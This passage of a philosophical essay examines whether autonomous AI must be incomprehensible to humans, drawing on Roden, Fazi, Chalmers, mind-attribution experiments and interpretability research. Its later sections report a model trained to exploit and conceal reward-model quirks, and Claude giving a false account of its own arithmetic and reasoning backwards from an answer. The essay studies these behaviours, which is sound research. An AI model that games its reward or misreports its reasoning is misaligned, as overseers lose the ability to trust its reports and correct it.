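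The last two steps are weaker still. Dogs and chess computers don't need to talk about beliefs, yet people ascribe beliefs to both, and Dennett's intentional stance depends on such ascriptions. Roden must therefore also claim that outsiders couldn't use talk of beliefs.

An agent that might rewire itself at any moment would be hard for outsiders to predict, but they could still interpret what it had already done. Suppose the agent spends Monday moving its computers to higher ground as a river rises, and that night deletes all its concern about floods. An observer can say that on Monday it believed a flood was coming and wanted to protect its computers, and that on Tuesday it no longer did. This explains what the agent did on Monday, even though it didn't help predict Tuesday. Likewise, a woman who loses her memory in a car crash still had beliefs before the crash.

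An agent that rewired itself every few seconds might never behave consistently long enough to be interpretable, but it would also have trouble finishing anything. Roden supposes that a hyperplastic agent has an "Agenda", which includes staying alive and staying hyperplastic. If it keeps to this agenda through a thousand changes, an observer can learn at least that much about what it is trying to do. Roden argues that the agenda could not be stated in psychological terms and would have to specify physical states. That doesn't make it unintelligible. A temperature of 70 degrees is a physical state too, and anyone who knows that a thermostat is set to keep a room at 70 degrees understands what the thermostat is doing.

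Roden limits the argument in two ways. In *On Reason and Spectral Machines*, he allows that hyperplastic agents might be interpretable to some creatures, though not to those that interpret one another through language as humans do. He also calls hyperplasticity an ideal limit that may not be possible in worlds like ours.

The argument also applies only to agents at or near that limit. A machine could pursue its own aims without ever rewriting itself, so the argument doesn't show that autonomy requires opacity. At most, it gives some support to the correlational reading, because machines that redesign themselves more freely would probably be harder to interpret.

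### A paradox about radical aliens

A hyperplastic agent would be one example of what Roden calls a radical alien. Such beings give rise to a paradox, because each of these three statements is tempting and they cannot all be true:

- Radical aliens' behaviour is not interpretable as action.
- Radical aliens are agents.
- Nothing uninterpretable is an agent.

The view that agents must be interpretable covers every possible agent, however strange its history or structure. If the interpreters are human, holding this view takes great confidence that the concepts people developed for dealing with one another would apply to all these agents.

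Denying the second claim keeps agency tied to interpretation, but it makes agency depend on the abilities of whoever is watching. If a machine took over a mine, defended it, and started turning the ore into structures that nobody could make sense of, the mine's owners could say that the machine was not an agent, but they would still have to deal with it. Roden stages the dispute as a dialogue between the sea monsters Scylla and Charybdis, and gives this position to Charybdis. He thinks the position leads to the unhelpful claim that agents are whatever people call agents.

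Taking the Scylla option means denying the third statement and accepting that there could be agents nobody would recognise. Something else must then distinguish an unrecognisable agent from a hurricane. Functional autonomy may not do this because, as Roden admits, a hyperplastic agent might not maintain itself in any familiar sense. Nothing about it has to stay the same except its hyperplasticity. He accepts that the concept of agency then becomes indeterminate, and that people can no longer use the disconnection thesis to identify disconnections when they happen.

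The paradox is easier to escape if we specify who must be able to do the interpreting, as in the example of the dog and the tax return. The first statement might mean that humans can't interpret radical aliens with their present concepts, and the third that nothing is an agent unless some possible interpreter could make sense of it. All three statements can then be true. What humans can interpret may also change. Walden's comparison of agency with art may illustrate this, since audiences who heard only noise in a new kind of music have sometimes learned to hear what the composer was doing.

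This reading allows an autonomous machine to be incomprehensible to humans but does not require it. Such a machine would also be hard to recognise. If engineers could find no aims in a machine's behaviour, they would struggle to tell whether it was autonomous but radically alien, or broken.

### Whether machine and human concepts have a common measure

Roden's agents are imaginary, but Fazi (2021), in *Beyond Human*, argues that a similar barrier already exists in ordinary neural networks. She says the abstractions that networks form are incommensurable with those that humans form. The word comes from Greek mathematics, where it describes two lengths that no common unit measures exactly, such as the side and diagonal of a square. In 1962 the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend used it for successive scientific theories whose terms and methods don't match.

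One of Fazi's examples is a program that learns to read handwritten digits. A person might recognise a zero because it looks like an upright oval. The program receives thousands of scanned zeros as grids of numbers recording how dark each pixel is, and learns complex patterns that no human would have picked out. Fazi thinks no one can compare these two ways of abstracting, because humans and machines have no shared experience to compare them against.

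Fazi treats independence from human knowledge as a form of autonomy. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves, with no human games to copy. Fazi considers it autonomous in two ways, because both its outputs and its training material are somewhat independent of human knowledge. She warns that researchers who try to translate a network's operations into human terms may find nothing to translate, because humans could never have represented those operations.

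Her comparison is uneven, though, because she compares the program's mechanism with a person's description of a zero. The person's visual system also starts from patterns of light and dark, and nobody can tell by introspection how it turns them into an oval. If researchers compared the two mechanisms, the gap might be smaller. They can certainly compare the results, since people and programs can sort the same scans and make mistakes on different ones.

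Fazi says only that comparison will always be partial, not that it is impossible. She also takes from Kuhn the point that people can interpret a term that has no translation. English had no equivalent for the German word *Schadenfreude*, but English speakers learned what it meant and started using it. Similarly, researchers have extracted unfamiliar concepts from a chess program and taught them to grandmasters.

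Even if the two kinds of abstraction had nothing in common, this would be a limited kind of autonomy. A program that reads postcodes may form its own representation of a zero, but it has no aims of its own, and the post office decides what it reads.

### Reading a machine's attitudes from its workings

Chalmers's proposed thought log would let researchers interpret a machine even if it arrived at its beliefs in a very unfamiliar way. The proposal builds on the philosopher David Lewis's version of radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour to go on, whereas Lewis's knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and has to work out from this what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody knows that much about a human brain, but Chalmers points out that researchers can know nearly everything about the algorithm an AI system runs. They can also find out what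 the system would do under different conditions.

In Chalmers's simplest example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A better log would also record which attitudes led to which others, and so give the system's reasons. Such a log would provide much of what Hooker and Kim require of an autonomous machine, but the machine would not have to state the reasons itself.

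To write such a log, researchers need principles for deciding what an internal state represents. Chalmers describes two that most theories use in some form. The first is that a state represents what it carries information about, so a network unit that becomes active mainly when the input shows cats probably represents cats. The second is based on what the state does, so if strengthening that unit makes the system talk about cats or look for them, that is further evidence that the unit represents cats. The second principle also applies to desires, because a system that wants something tends to act in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true.

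Researchers can already read some simple facts from a language model's activity. One method that Chalmers describes can find the fact that Greg lives in Italy by detecting the name, the country and the pattern that binds them together. But researchers have to decide in advance what kinds of fact to look for, and to train the detectors they need cases where they already know the truth. In early 2025 Chalmers saw no obvious way to extend this approach from beliefs to goals, which matter more for autonomy, and he expected the whole project to take decades. He also allows that a system may have attitudes to propositions that no human sentence expresses. People might then have to invent a notation for them, and an extensive one if Fazi is right.

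*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises the objection that there may be no single correct log. The problem goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued in 1960 that incompatible translations of a language could fit all the evidence equally well. Likewise, incompatible sets of beliefs and desires might make equally good sense of an AI agent's behaviour and internal organisation. The contents of the log would then depend partly on the interpreter's choices.

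Suppose that an AI agent managing a warehouse buys flood insurance for 3 units of its budget. One interpreter says that the agent puts the chance of a flood at 10% and values the damage at 40 units, so it expects to lose 0.1 × 40 = 4, which is more than the insurance costs. Another says that it puts the chance at 40% and values the damage at 10, which gives the same expected loss. Both readings explain why the agent bought the insurance and why it would refuse to pay 5. Changing the price would not show which interpreter is right, because the agent's choice depends only on the chance multiplied by the damage.

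Other evidence might separate them. The agent may state a probability when asked, or researchers may find an internal state that follows the river forecast. An interpreter like Lewis's can use this evidence, so indeterminacy is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on behaviour alone. Chalmers says that theories based on use often leave many indeterminacies, and that philosophers increasingly combine use with information. The 2026 abstract leaves room for his project, since it concludes that people should either give up the idea that interpretation fixes what a system believes or find and justify constraints strict enough to give one answer.

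Some indeterminacy may remain, but Quine was writing about human beings. If people can have beliefs and aims of their own despite his argument, machines can too. Davidson compared rival interpretations to temperature scales, which use different numbers for the same temperature, such as 20°C and 68°F.

In other cases, the choice between two readings matters. An assistant that wants to help its users and one that only wants their approval may behave identically for months, then very differently once a user cannot check the advice. What each would do is a fact, and a log that failed to distinguish the two assistants would omit it. But if two readings agree about what a system would do in every possible situation, and fit its internal workings equally well, it is hard to see what anyone would lose by choosing either.

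Indeterminacy also does not support the idea that autonomous machines must be uninterpretable. Two interpretations make good sense of what the warehouse agent does, whereas an uninterpretable system would have none.

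## Why machines we cannot explain seem to have minds

The opacity thesis, which holds that an AI must be incomprehensible to humans to count as autonomous, appeals to people more than the arguments for it justify. This may be because people tend to attribute minds to machines that puzzle them, and to stop doing so once they learn how the machines work. This habit would make the thesis feel right whether or not it is true.

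Weizenbaum (1966) wrote in *ELIZA* that programs could dazzle even experienced observers, but that once someone explains a program plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum wanted his explanation of ELIZA, his own program, which held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist, to have this effect on readers.

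ELIZA looked for keywords in what the user typed, split the sentence around them and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. One such rule turns "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" Weizenbaum compared ELIZA to a foreigner who catches only the words "I am" and wants to seem sympathetic. He chose psychotherapy because a therapist can act as if they know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

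People have done something similar with the term "artificial intelligence". Playing chess, reading handwriting and finding the quickest route across a city were once problems for AI, but when programs could do these things reliably, many people started to think of those programs as ordinary software. This is often called the AI effect. Weizenbaum's remark would explain it if people had learned how the programs worked, but few drivers could say how their phone chooses a route. They have just got used to it. So familiarity can probably make a machine seem less intelligent even to users who don't know how it works.

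The magic does not always crumble when people learn about a program. The Open University's *a very brief history ai* quotes Weizenbaum's story about his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and surely knew that it was only a program, yet asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Korducki, in an article for History.com, writes that users still credited ELIZA with understanding and empathy after they heard how rudimentary it was. But hearing that a program is simple is different from following its rules, and Weizenbaum's claim that the magic crumbles was about observers who could have written the program themselves.

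### Unpredictable gadgets

The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1757 that people who do not know what causes events ascribe thought, reason and passion to the unknown causes. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested a modern version of this idea in six studies in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010). They propose that people ascribe minds to things partly because they want to understand, predict and control their surroundings, a desire called effectance motivation. People know a lot about human minds, so they can try to predict what a puzzling object will do by treating it as if it had one.

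In the first study, students whose computers went wrong more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (r = 0.52, 49 students) or, in a separate group, beliefs and desires (r = 0.34, 63 students). These correlations don't show that the malfunctions led students to say this, because people who know little about computers might both have more trouble with them and talk about them more loosely.

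The next four studies were experiments. In one, 32 people read about 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read only that it would do one or the other. They all rated how far each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions.

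| What differed | People | Mind ascribed | Mind ascribed in the comparison | Scale | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable or predictable gadgets | 32 | 2.02 | 1.69 | 1–7 | d = 1.03 |
| The same, in a brain scanner | 23 | 2.73 | 1.58 | 1–5 | d = 1.36 |
| A robot that said yes half the time, or mostly gave one answer | 55 | 1.87 | 1.57 (mostly yes), 1.26 (mostly no) | 1–5 | r = 0.34 |
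| Payment for predicting a robot, or no payment | 63 | 2.20 | 1.65 | 1–7 | d = 0.56 |

The average ratings for the two kinds of gadget differ by only a third of a point, which is about a third of a standard deviation of the ratings. The reported effect size d, which measures a difference in standard deviations, is higher at 1.03, probably because each person rated both kinds of gadget and a small difference can be very consistent from person to person. An average of 2.02 is also close to the bottom of the scale, so unpredictability made people only slightly less sure that a gadget such as an alarm clock has no mind.

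Waytz and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. People found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so they were not just rating them higher on everything. In a separate survey of 39 people, 62% said that predictable movement was more typical of humans, so the word "unpredictable" probably did not just remind participants of people. The scans showed more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex that people use when they think about other minds, though that region has other functions too.

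In the third experiment, visitors to a Chicago museum asked what they believed was the operating system of a robot called Asimo ten yes-or-no questions. The answers were random and unrelated to the questions, but in some cases they were weighted towards yes or no. People ascribed more mind to the system when its answers were evenly split than when they were mostly no. The difference between evenly split and mostly yes answers was not significant.

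The payment experiment tested the motive more directly. Everyone watched the same videos of a robot, but people who were paid a dollar for each correct prediction of its next action ascribed more mind to it. They also rated it somewhat higher on qualities such as efficiency, so the money may have raised their ratings in general. In the sixth study, 42 people felt that they understood things better and could predict them better after describing them in human terms. Waytz and colleagues didn't check whether the participants' predictions actually improved. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) lists other studies that link the wish for mastery to ascribing minds, including some about how people think of God.

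These experiments are weaker evidence about machines we cannot explain, because they changed how predictable or controllable a machine seemed, and Clocky's owner might know exactly how it picks between running and jumping. They also concern things that most people doubt have minds. In Nahmias and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, most participants credited a human voter with free will even though the voter was perfectly predictable.

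### A robot with its priorities on display

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, expected that explaining a robot's behaviour would have the opposite effect to making it unpredictable. Their robot was a cheap tracked vehicle that moved around a pen looking for humans. It had six drives with different priorities, including sleeping to save its battery, avoiding obstacles and roaming. Half of the observers saw only the robot, and the others also saw a live diagram that lit up whichever drive was active.

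In the first experiment, 45 people watched a video online. The diagram raised their average score for understanding the robot from 1.86 to 3.39 out of 6, and the share who said the robot was thinking from 36% to 65% (p = 0.050, at the usual threshold for significance). In the second, 55 adults watched the robot itself at a science centre in Bristol. Understanding rose from 1.89 to 3.52, but the share who thought the robot was thinking rose only from 46% to 56%, which could easily be chance. Ratings of the robot's intelligence barely changed in either experiment.

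Across the two experiments, about 30 of the 50 people who saw the diagram thought the robot was thinking, compared with 21 of the 50 who did not see it. The sample is too small to show that explaining a robot makes people more likely to believe it is thinking, but there is no sign that this explanation made them less likely to. Wortham and colleagues suggest that people assume moving around a room is easy, and that the number of steps involved surprised the participants.

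The kind of explanation may matter too. The diagram explained the robot by its aims and priorities, using names like "Detect Human" for its drives. A diagram of its motor voltages might have had a different effect. Even the drives left room for error, and one observer with a scientific or technical degree wondered whether the robot was going to throw something into a bucket.

### Explaining chatbots

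When asked directly, many people give something like the reasoning behind the opacity thesis. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), participants said whether they thought chatbots were responsible for their actions and explained why. The most common reason, which 39% gave, was that chatbots are just programmed code and have no agency. But learning about the code does not seem to change people's views much.

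In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) based three short videos on Dennett's stances. One explained how language models generate text, one described the tasks they suit, and one presented them as possible companions with intentions. The participants, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI, watched one video or none, then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other groups. The video about how the models work made no clear difference, and a second experiment with 604 people nine months later had the same result.

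People already gave emotional capacities very low ratings, so an explanation could hardly reduce them. But ratings of cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, averaged 4.47 outside the companion group, so they had plenty of room to fall. The mechanical video did have some effect, since people who watched it were less inclined to go along with answers that contradicted themselves. Still, a five-minute video can explain a language model only in outline, and a much fuller explanation might have more effect.

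In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted for a month with Day, a companion chatbot whose goals for the conversations the researchers had not disclosed. Half of the participants said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. Eight said that it felt fake when it kept returning to the same topics, which fits the idea that predictable machines seem less like agents.

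The researchers then showed participants the goals, the profile Day kept of each of them, and its strategy, which was either to dig deeper or to keep changing the subject. This changed how all 22 saw their conversations, and some were disenchanted. One had thought Day "learned" not to go deeper, but now realised that this version never went deeper. Yet participants still said that Day "wanted depth" or "decided to move on", and 16 still credited it with adapting to them. Users in *A Life of Its Own* similarly knew they were talking to a machine but still felt that it had a mind. One said she knew AI had no consciousness, but her companion felt more like a being with a soul.

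It is hard to know how literally to take such remarks. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, points out that people can use the same words to express anything from pretence to delusion. Someone who says Day "wanted depth" may mean no more than a driver who says the car doesn't want to start.

Longoni, in *Lower artificial intelligence literacy predicts greater AI receptivity*, reports that people who know less about AI are more likely to see it as magical, which makes them more receptive to it. But seeing AI as magical is not the same as thinking it has a mind. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) cites a survey by Colombatto and Fleming in which more frequent users of ChatGPT attributed more consciousness to it. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that greater transparency makes agents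 seem more intelligent, perhaps because users take an explanation as a sign that the machine has reasons.

A chatbot's manner also affects how human it seems. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, varied how warm, competent and empathetic chatbots were in more than 2,000 interactions with 115 people. Warmth and an apparent grasp of the user's feelings predicted how human the chatbots seemed, but competence did not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in language that resembles human communication, much as people see faces in clouds.

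### Whether the impression is evidence

Suppose that baffling machines do tend to strike people as acting for themselves. Someone who doubts that this impression is worth much could argue as follows:

1. When people cannot predict or explain a machine, this alone gives them the impression that it acts for itself, whether or not it does.
2. If people would have an impression whether or not it was correct, then having it is no evidence that it is correct.
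3. So the impression that a baffling machine acts for itself is no evidence that it does.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it undermines a belief by explaining where the belief came from. How much the impression is worth depends on the ratio

P(impression | agent) / P(impression | not an agent)

Suppose that 10% of the machines we cannot explain are agents. If 80% of the agents and 80% of the others seem to observers to have minds, a machine that seems to have one still has a 10% chance of being an agent. If only 60% of the others seem to have minds, the chance rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.54), or about 13%.

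The museum experiment supports the first premise. Asimo's answers were random in every version, so it was no more of an agent in one than in another, yet people ascribed different amounts of mind to it. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* recommends asking whether the machine changed when people's attributions did. In the payment experiment, nothing about the robot changed.

But the premise is too strong. Unpredictability never raised the average rating by much more than a point, and the evidence on chatbots suggests that warmth and fluent language also matter. Those causes are not obviously connected with autonomy either, so the impression of a mind is not much more reliable. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy with ELIZA even though she knew what it was, but ELIZA understood nothing she typed.

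The usual reply to debunking arguments is that an impression can have a known cause and still be correct. A man who hears a noise at night may think there is a burglar because he is nervous, and there may still be a burglar. Half of Day's users correctly sensed an agenda, although the agenda came from the system its designers had built. People also ascribe minds to one another partly to predict what they will do, and nobody concludes from this that other people are mindless.

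A debunker can accept all of this, because the argument is about whether the impression is good evidence, not whether it is true. The nervous man still needs to look for a broken window. A better reply is that the cause of an impression may be connected with the truth. A doctor may feel uneasy about a patient because of a slight change in skin colour that she has not consciously noticed, and her unease is worth taking seriously. If autonomous machines are more likely to be baffling, an impression that comes from bafflement would be informative in the same way.

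That reply is sound, but it depends on the evidential reading of the opacity thesis, so it cannot support that reading. Someone who already knows that a machine is baffling learns nothing more about it from the feeling that it has a mind, because the bafflement produces that feeling. We have to examine machines to find out whether opacity and autonomy go together.

The disenchantment that Weizenbaum described can be debunked in a similar way. If people ascribe aims to a machine partly to help them predict it, they may stop when they find an easier way to predict it, even if it still has those aims. Dennett's chess computer, for example, would still have its aims if its designers could calculate every move. So when people stop seeing a machine as an agent, that is weak evidence that it never was one. ELIZA's rules are better evidence that it was not an agent, because they could turn "I am"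 followed by any words into "How long have you been" followed by the same words, whatever they meant.

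## What interpretability research finds inside capable systems

People can learn why ELIZA replied as it did by reading its rules. Nobody wrote the rules a trained network follows, so researchers have to study its activity while it runs to learn how it works. Their experiments have begun to show whether a machine can guide its own behaviour in ways people understand.

### How researchers look inside

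The simplest tool is a probe. Researchers record a network's activations on many examples where they know the answer to some question, then train a small classifier to predict that answer from the activations alone. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score, wₖ · g, where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of weights for that answer, and picks the highest-scoring answer. Suppose two activations in a chess program are 3 and 1, and the probe's weights are (1, −1) for "in check" and (−1, 1) for "not in check". The scores are 3 − 1 = 2 and −3 + 1 = −2, so the probe picks "in check". *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero, which was trained without human games.

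A probe detects only the concepts that researchers train it to detect. To find concepts they haven't thought of, researchers split a network's activity into features, which are patterns that often stand for something recognisable. Single neurons had seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated things, and many researchers concluded that networks spread each concept over several neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 fire together for "cat" and neurons 1 and 3 for "chair", so activity of (1, 1, 0) means a cat, (1, 0, 1) a chair, and (2, 1, 1) both. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a long list of such patterns and rewrites any activity as the sum of a few of them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a very small language model. Researchers label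 a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a replacement model from 30 million features to roughly reproduce the original's activity, and graphed which features raised or lowered the activity of others as the model produced an answer. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas", and then from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". Another path runs directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

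None of this yet shows what causes the answer. A probe may pick up information that a network carries but never uses. The graphs trace causes, but only in the replacement model, which is an imperfect copy of the original. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by altering features in the original model. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had only been repeating a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state would have made no difference. Emmanuel Ameisen, who worked on the study, says in O'Reilly's *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability* that someone would investigate a mouse the same way, by turning a part off to see whether the mouse stops doing what they think that part does.

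Altering a network can mislead researchers too, because a strong enough alteration will change almost any behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues had to set the "synonym" features to six times their normal activation to make the model give synonyms instead of antonyms. An alteration is better evidence when researchers have predicted a specific change in behaviour and an equally strong random alteration doesn't produce it.

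### Planning a rhyme

The researchers gave Claude a first line in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that the researchers had expected Claude to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line, because language models write one token at a time.

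Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model end the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to the rhyme. The same kind of change at any other point did not affect the last word. Lindsey and colleagues then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other randomly chosen poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with the word they had chosen. For example, it added a lone white rabbit to a couplet about moonlight and green shelves to one about boxes of books.

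This is good evidence that the features guide the line, because the model wrote a different sentence leading up to the new last word rather than just swapping that word in. But the plan covers only one line of verse, and the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed the features in the other poems or the model does not always plan.

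### A planner that nobody built

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a program that learned the puzzle game Sokoban by trial and error over 250 million steps. In Sokoban, a player moves around a grid pushing boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. The program's designers gave it neither a planning procedure nor a model of how the game works. Earlier researchers had noticed that it played better when it had extra time before moving, which looked like planning, but a large collection of rules of thumb might have produced the same behaviour.

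Bush and colleagues counted the program as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the program would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never. Each of the simplest probes used only the 32 activations for one square in one layer, so it had 160 weights (32 for each output) and little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. These probes did far better than probes that were given the board but not the activations.

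The answers, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes changed as the program computed. In one level, it replaced an obvious route that turned out to be blocked with a longer one. It extended routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Bush and colleagues compare this to parallel bidirectional search, which differs from the planning methods engineers usually build into such programs. When they made the program stand still for five steps, the routes became better predictions of its later actions.

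To test whether the plans caused the moves, they designed levels with a short route and a long one. The program normally took the short route. The researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one:

new activations = old activations + wₖ

The researchers counted a success only if the program then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random weights of similar size. They used 200 levels in which the program could take more than one route and 200 in which a box could.

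| Layer altered | Program's route: probe weights | Program's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can steer the program away from it. Their results also varied widely between sets. But the probe weights did better in every layer, and the gap was very large for the program's own route. The weakest result was for boxes in the first layer.

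Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the program after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies from which probes could read the planned routes well were the ones that benefited from extra thinking time.

The program was unusually easy to study because its layers have the same eight-by-eight layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look for information about each square. They also found some evidence of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but say it remains an open question whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

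### A hidden aim

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a language model with an aim it had learned to conceal. Marks and colleagues had trained it on invented documents about the quirks of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to these documents, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, for example, and to poems that ended with a verse about the poem itself. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit some of the quirks and penalised it for mentioning them. It also began to exploit the others, including the extra verse, without being trained to.

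One feature represented the quirks described in the documents. It was active in all 100 short messages that the researchers formatted as a conversation with an assistant, whatever the subject. When they gave the model the same messages without that formatting, the feature was active in only one, a request for a poem. The model therefore represented the quirks whenever it was acting as an assistant.

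Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to about 12%. The model also tended to end a list of law schools with irrelevant advice. In 50 samples, it told the user to call the emergency services about crimes in 42% of answers and to vote in 56%. Suppressing the features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

The model had been rewarded directly for putting chocolate in recipes, and this quirk worked differently. When someone asked for the best ingredient for a soup, most of the push towards "chocolate" came from ordinary cooking features. The features for the quirks added only a little, though suppressing them still changed the answer to "vegetables". The extra verse depends mostly on a general tendency to please reward models, while the chocolate is largely a fixed habit, even though the two look like the same kind of oddity from outside.

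This is close to Jonathan Bennett's test for aims, which requires an aim to unify behaviour that would otherwise have nothing in common. Verses about poems and reminders to vote have little in common except that the model had learned that reward models scored them highly. Examining the model's internals gave stronger evidence of an aim than its behaviour alone could.

### Concepts that people had to learn

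The plans and aims described so far were easy to put into words once someone had found them. A machine might also rely on concepts that no human has, as Fazi warns. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to people.

The researchers represented each concept as a list of numbers v, a direction in the network's activity, and searched for concepts that would explain a plan (a deliberate sequence of moves). Among the lists that met a concept's requirements, they chose the one with the smallest total size, |v₁| + |v₂| + …. This tends to set most of the numbers to zero, which removes irrelevant information.

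The researchers then kept only the concepts that were new and teachable. A concept counted as new if it contained information that was in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. It counted as teachable if another AI program that didn't have the concept could learn it and do better at a related task. The researchers turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters.

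In one position, most players would capture with a rook to continue playing on the kingside, the half of the board where the kings start. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to begin regrouping its pieces on the other side, the only plan that keeps its advantage. After studying AlphaZero's moves in positions like this, all four grandmasters found its choices more often than before. Their comments also suggested that they understood its plans. Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero mostly combines familiar ideas in ways that human principles discourage.

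The study had four players and a before-and-after comparison, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. A more important limitation is that the researchers discarded concepts that another program couldn't learn, so their success doesn't show that everything AlphaZero knows is teachable. They also assumed that each concept corresponds to a single direction in the network, and would have missed any that don't. Still, the study is a counterexample to the idea that humans can never understand what a machine works out without their help.

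### What a model can report about itself

Rational autonomy requires an agent to state its reasons, so it matters whether a model's account of itself is true. Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case in which it isn't. To add 36 and 59, Claude used two paths at once. One estimated that the answer was near 92, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude said it had used the method taught in schools, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

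Claude had learned to add and to explain addition from different parts of its training, so its explanation needn't match how it adds. In another example, the model started from a target answer and worked backwards to invent an intermediate result that would lead to it. A reader of its written reasoning would have thought the intermediate result came first.

Researchers have since looked for signs that models have some direct access to their own states. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces how the experiments improved. Early ones measured only whether a model's reports about itself were accurate. But those reports can be accurate because the model was trained on many texts about language models, just as a medical student can describe her own liver correctly without feeling it. Later researchers therefore tested whether a model could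 predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic took a more direct approach in 2025 by putting a state into a model's activity and testing whether the model could report it. If researchers activate the concept of bread during a conversation about tax, for example, the model might detect only that something unusual has happened, or it might also identify the concept as bread. Williams and colleagues cite an analysis by Lederman and Mahowald, which concludes that Lindsey's results establish that models can detect such a change but not that they can identify its content.

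If that is right, a model may be able to tell that someone has interfered with it and still have to guess what they did, which is well short of knowing its own reasons. In the addition example, the researchers could explain how Claude reached its answer more accurately than Claude could. Keeping them ignorant would hardly have made Claude more rational. Claude lacked an accurate account of its own workings, which interpretability research might help to supply. People also give mistaken explanations of their own choices, though, so a few false reports don't rule out rational autonomy.

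### Whether networks were ever so opaque

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, published an essay called "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". It challenges the belief that single neurons are too jumbled to understand, which Cammarata had helped to spread. That belief had led researchers to split a network's activity into features.

Researchers' standard evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition program, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata re-examined it and concluded that it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* explains that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Rounded shapes lower its activation, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already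 Clean'*.

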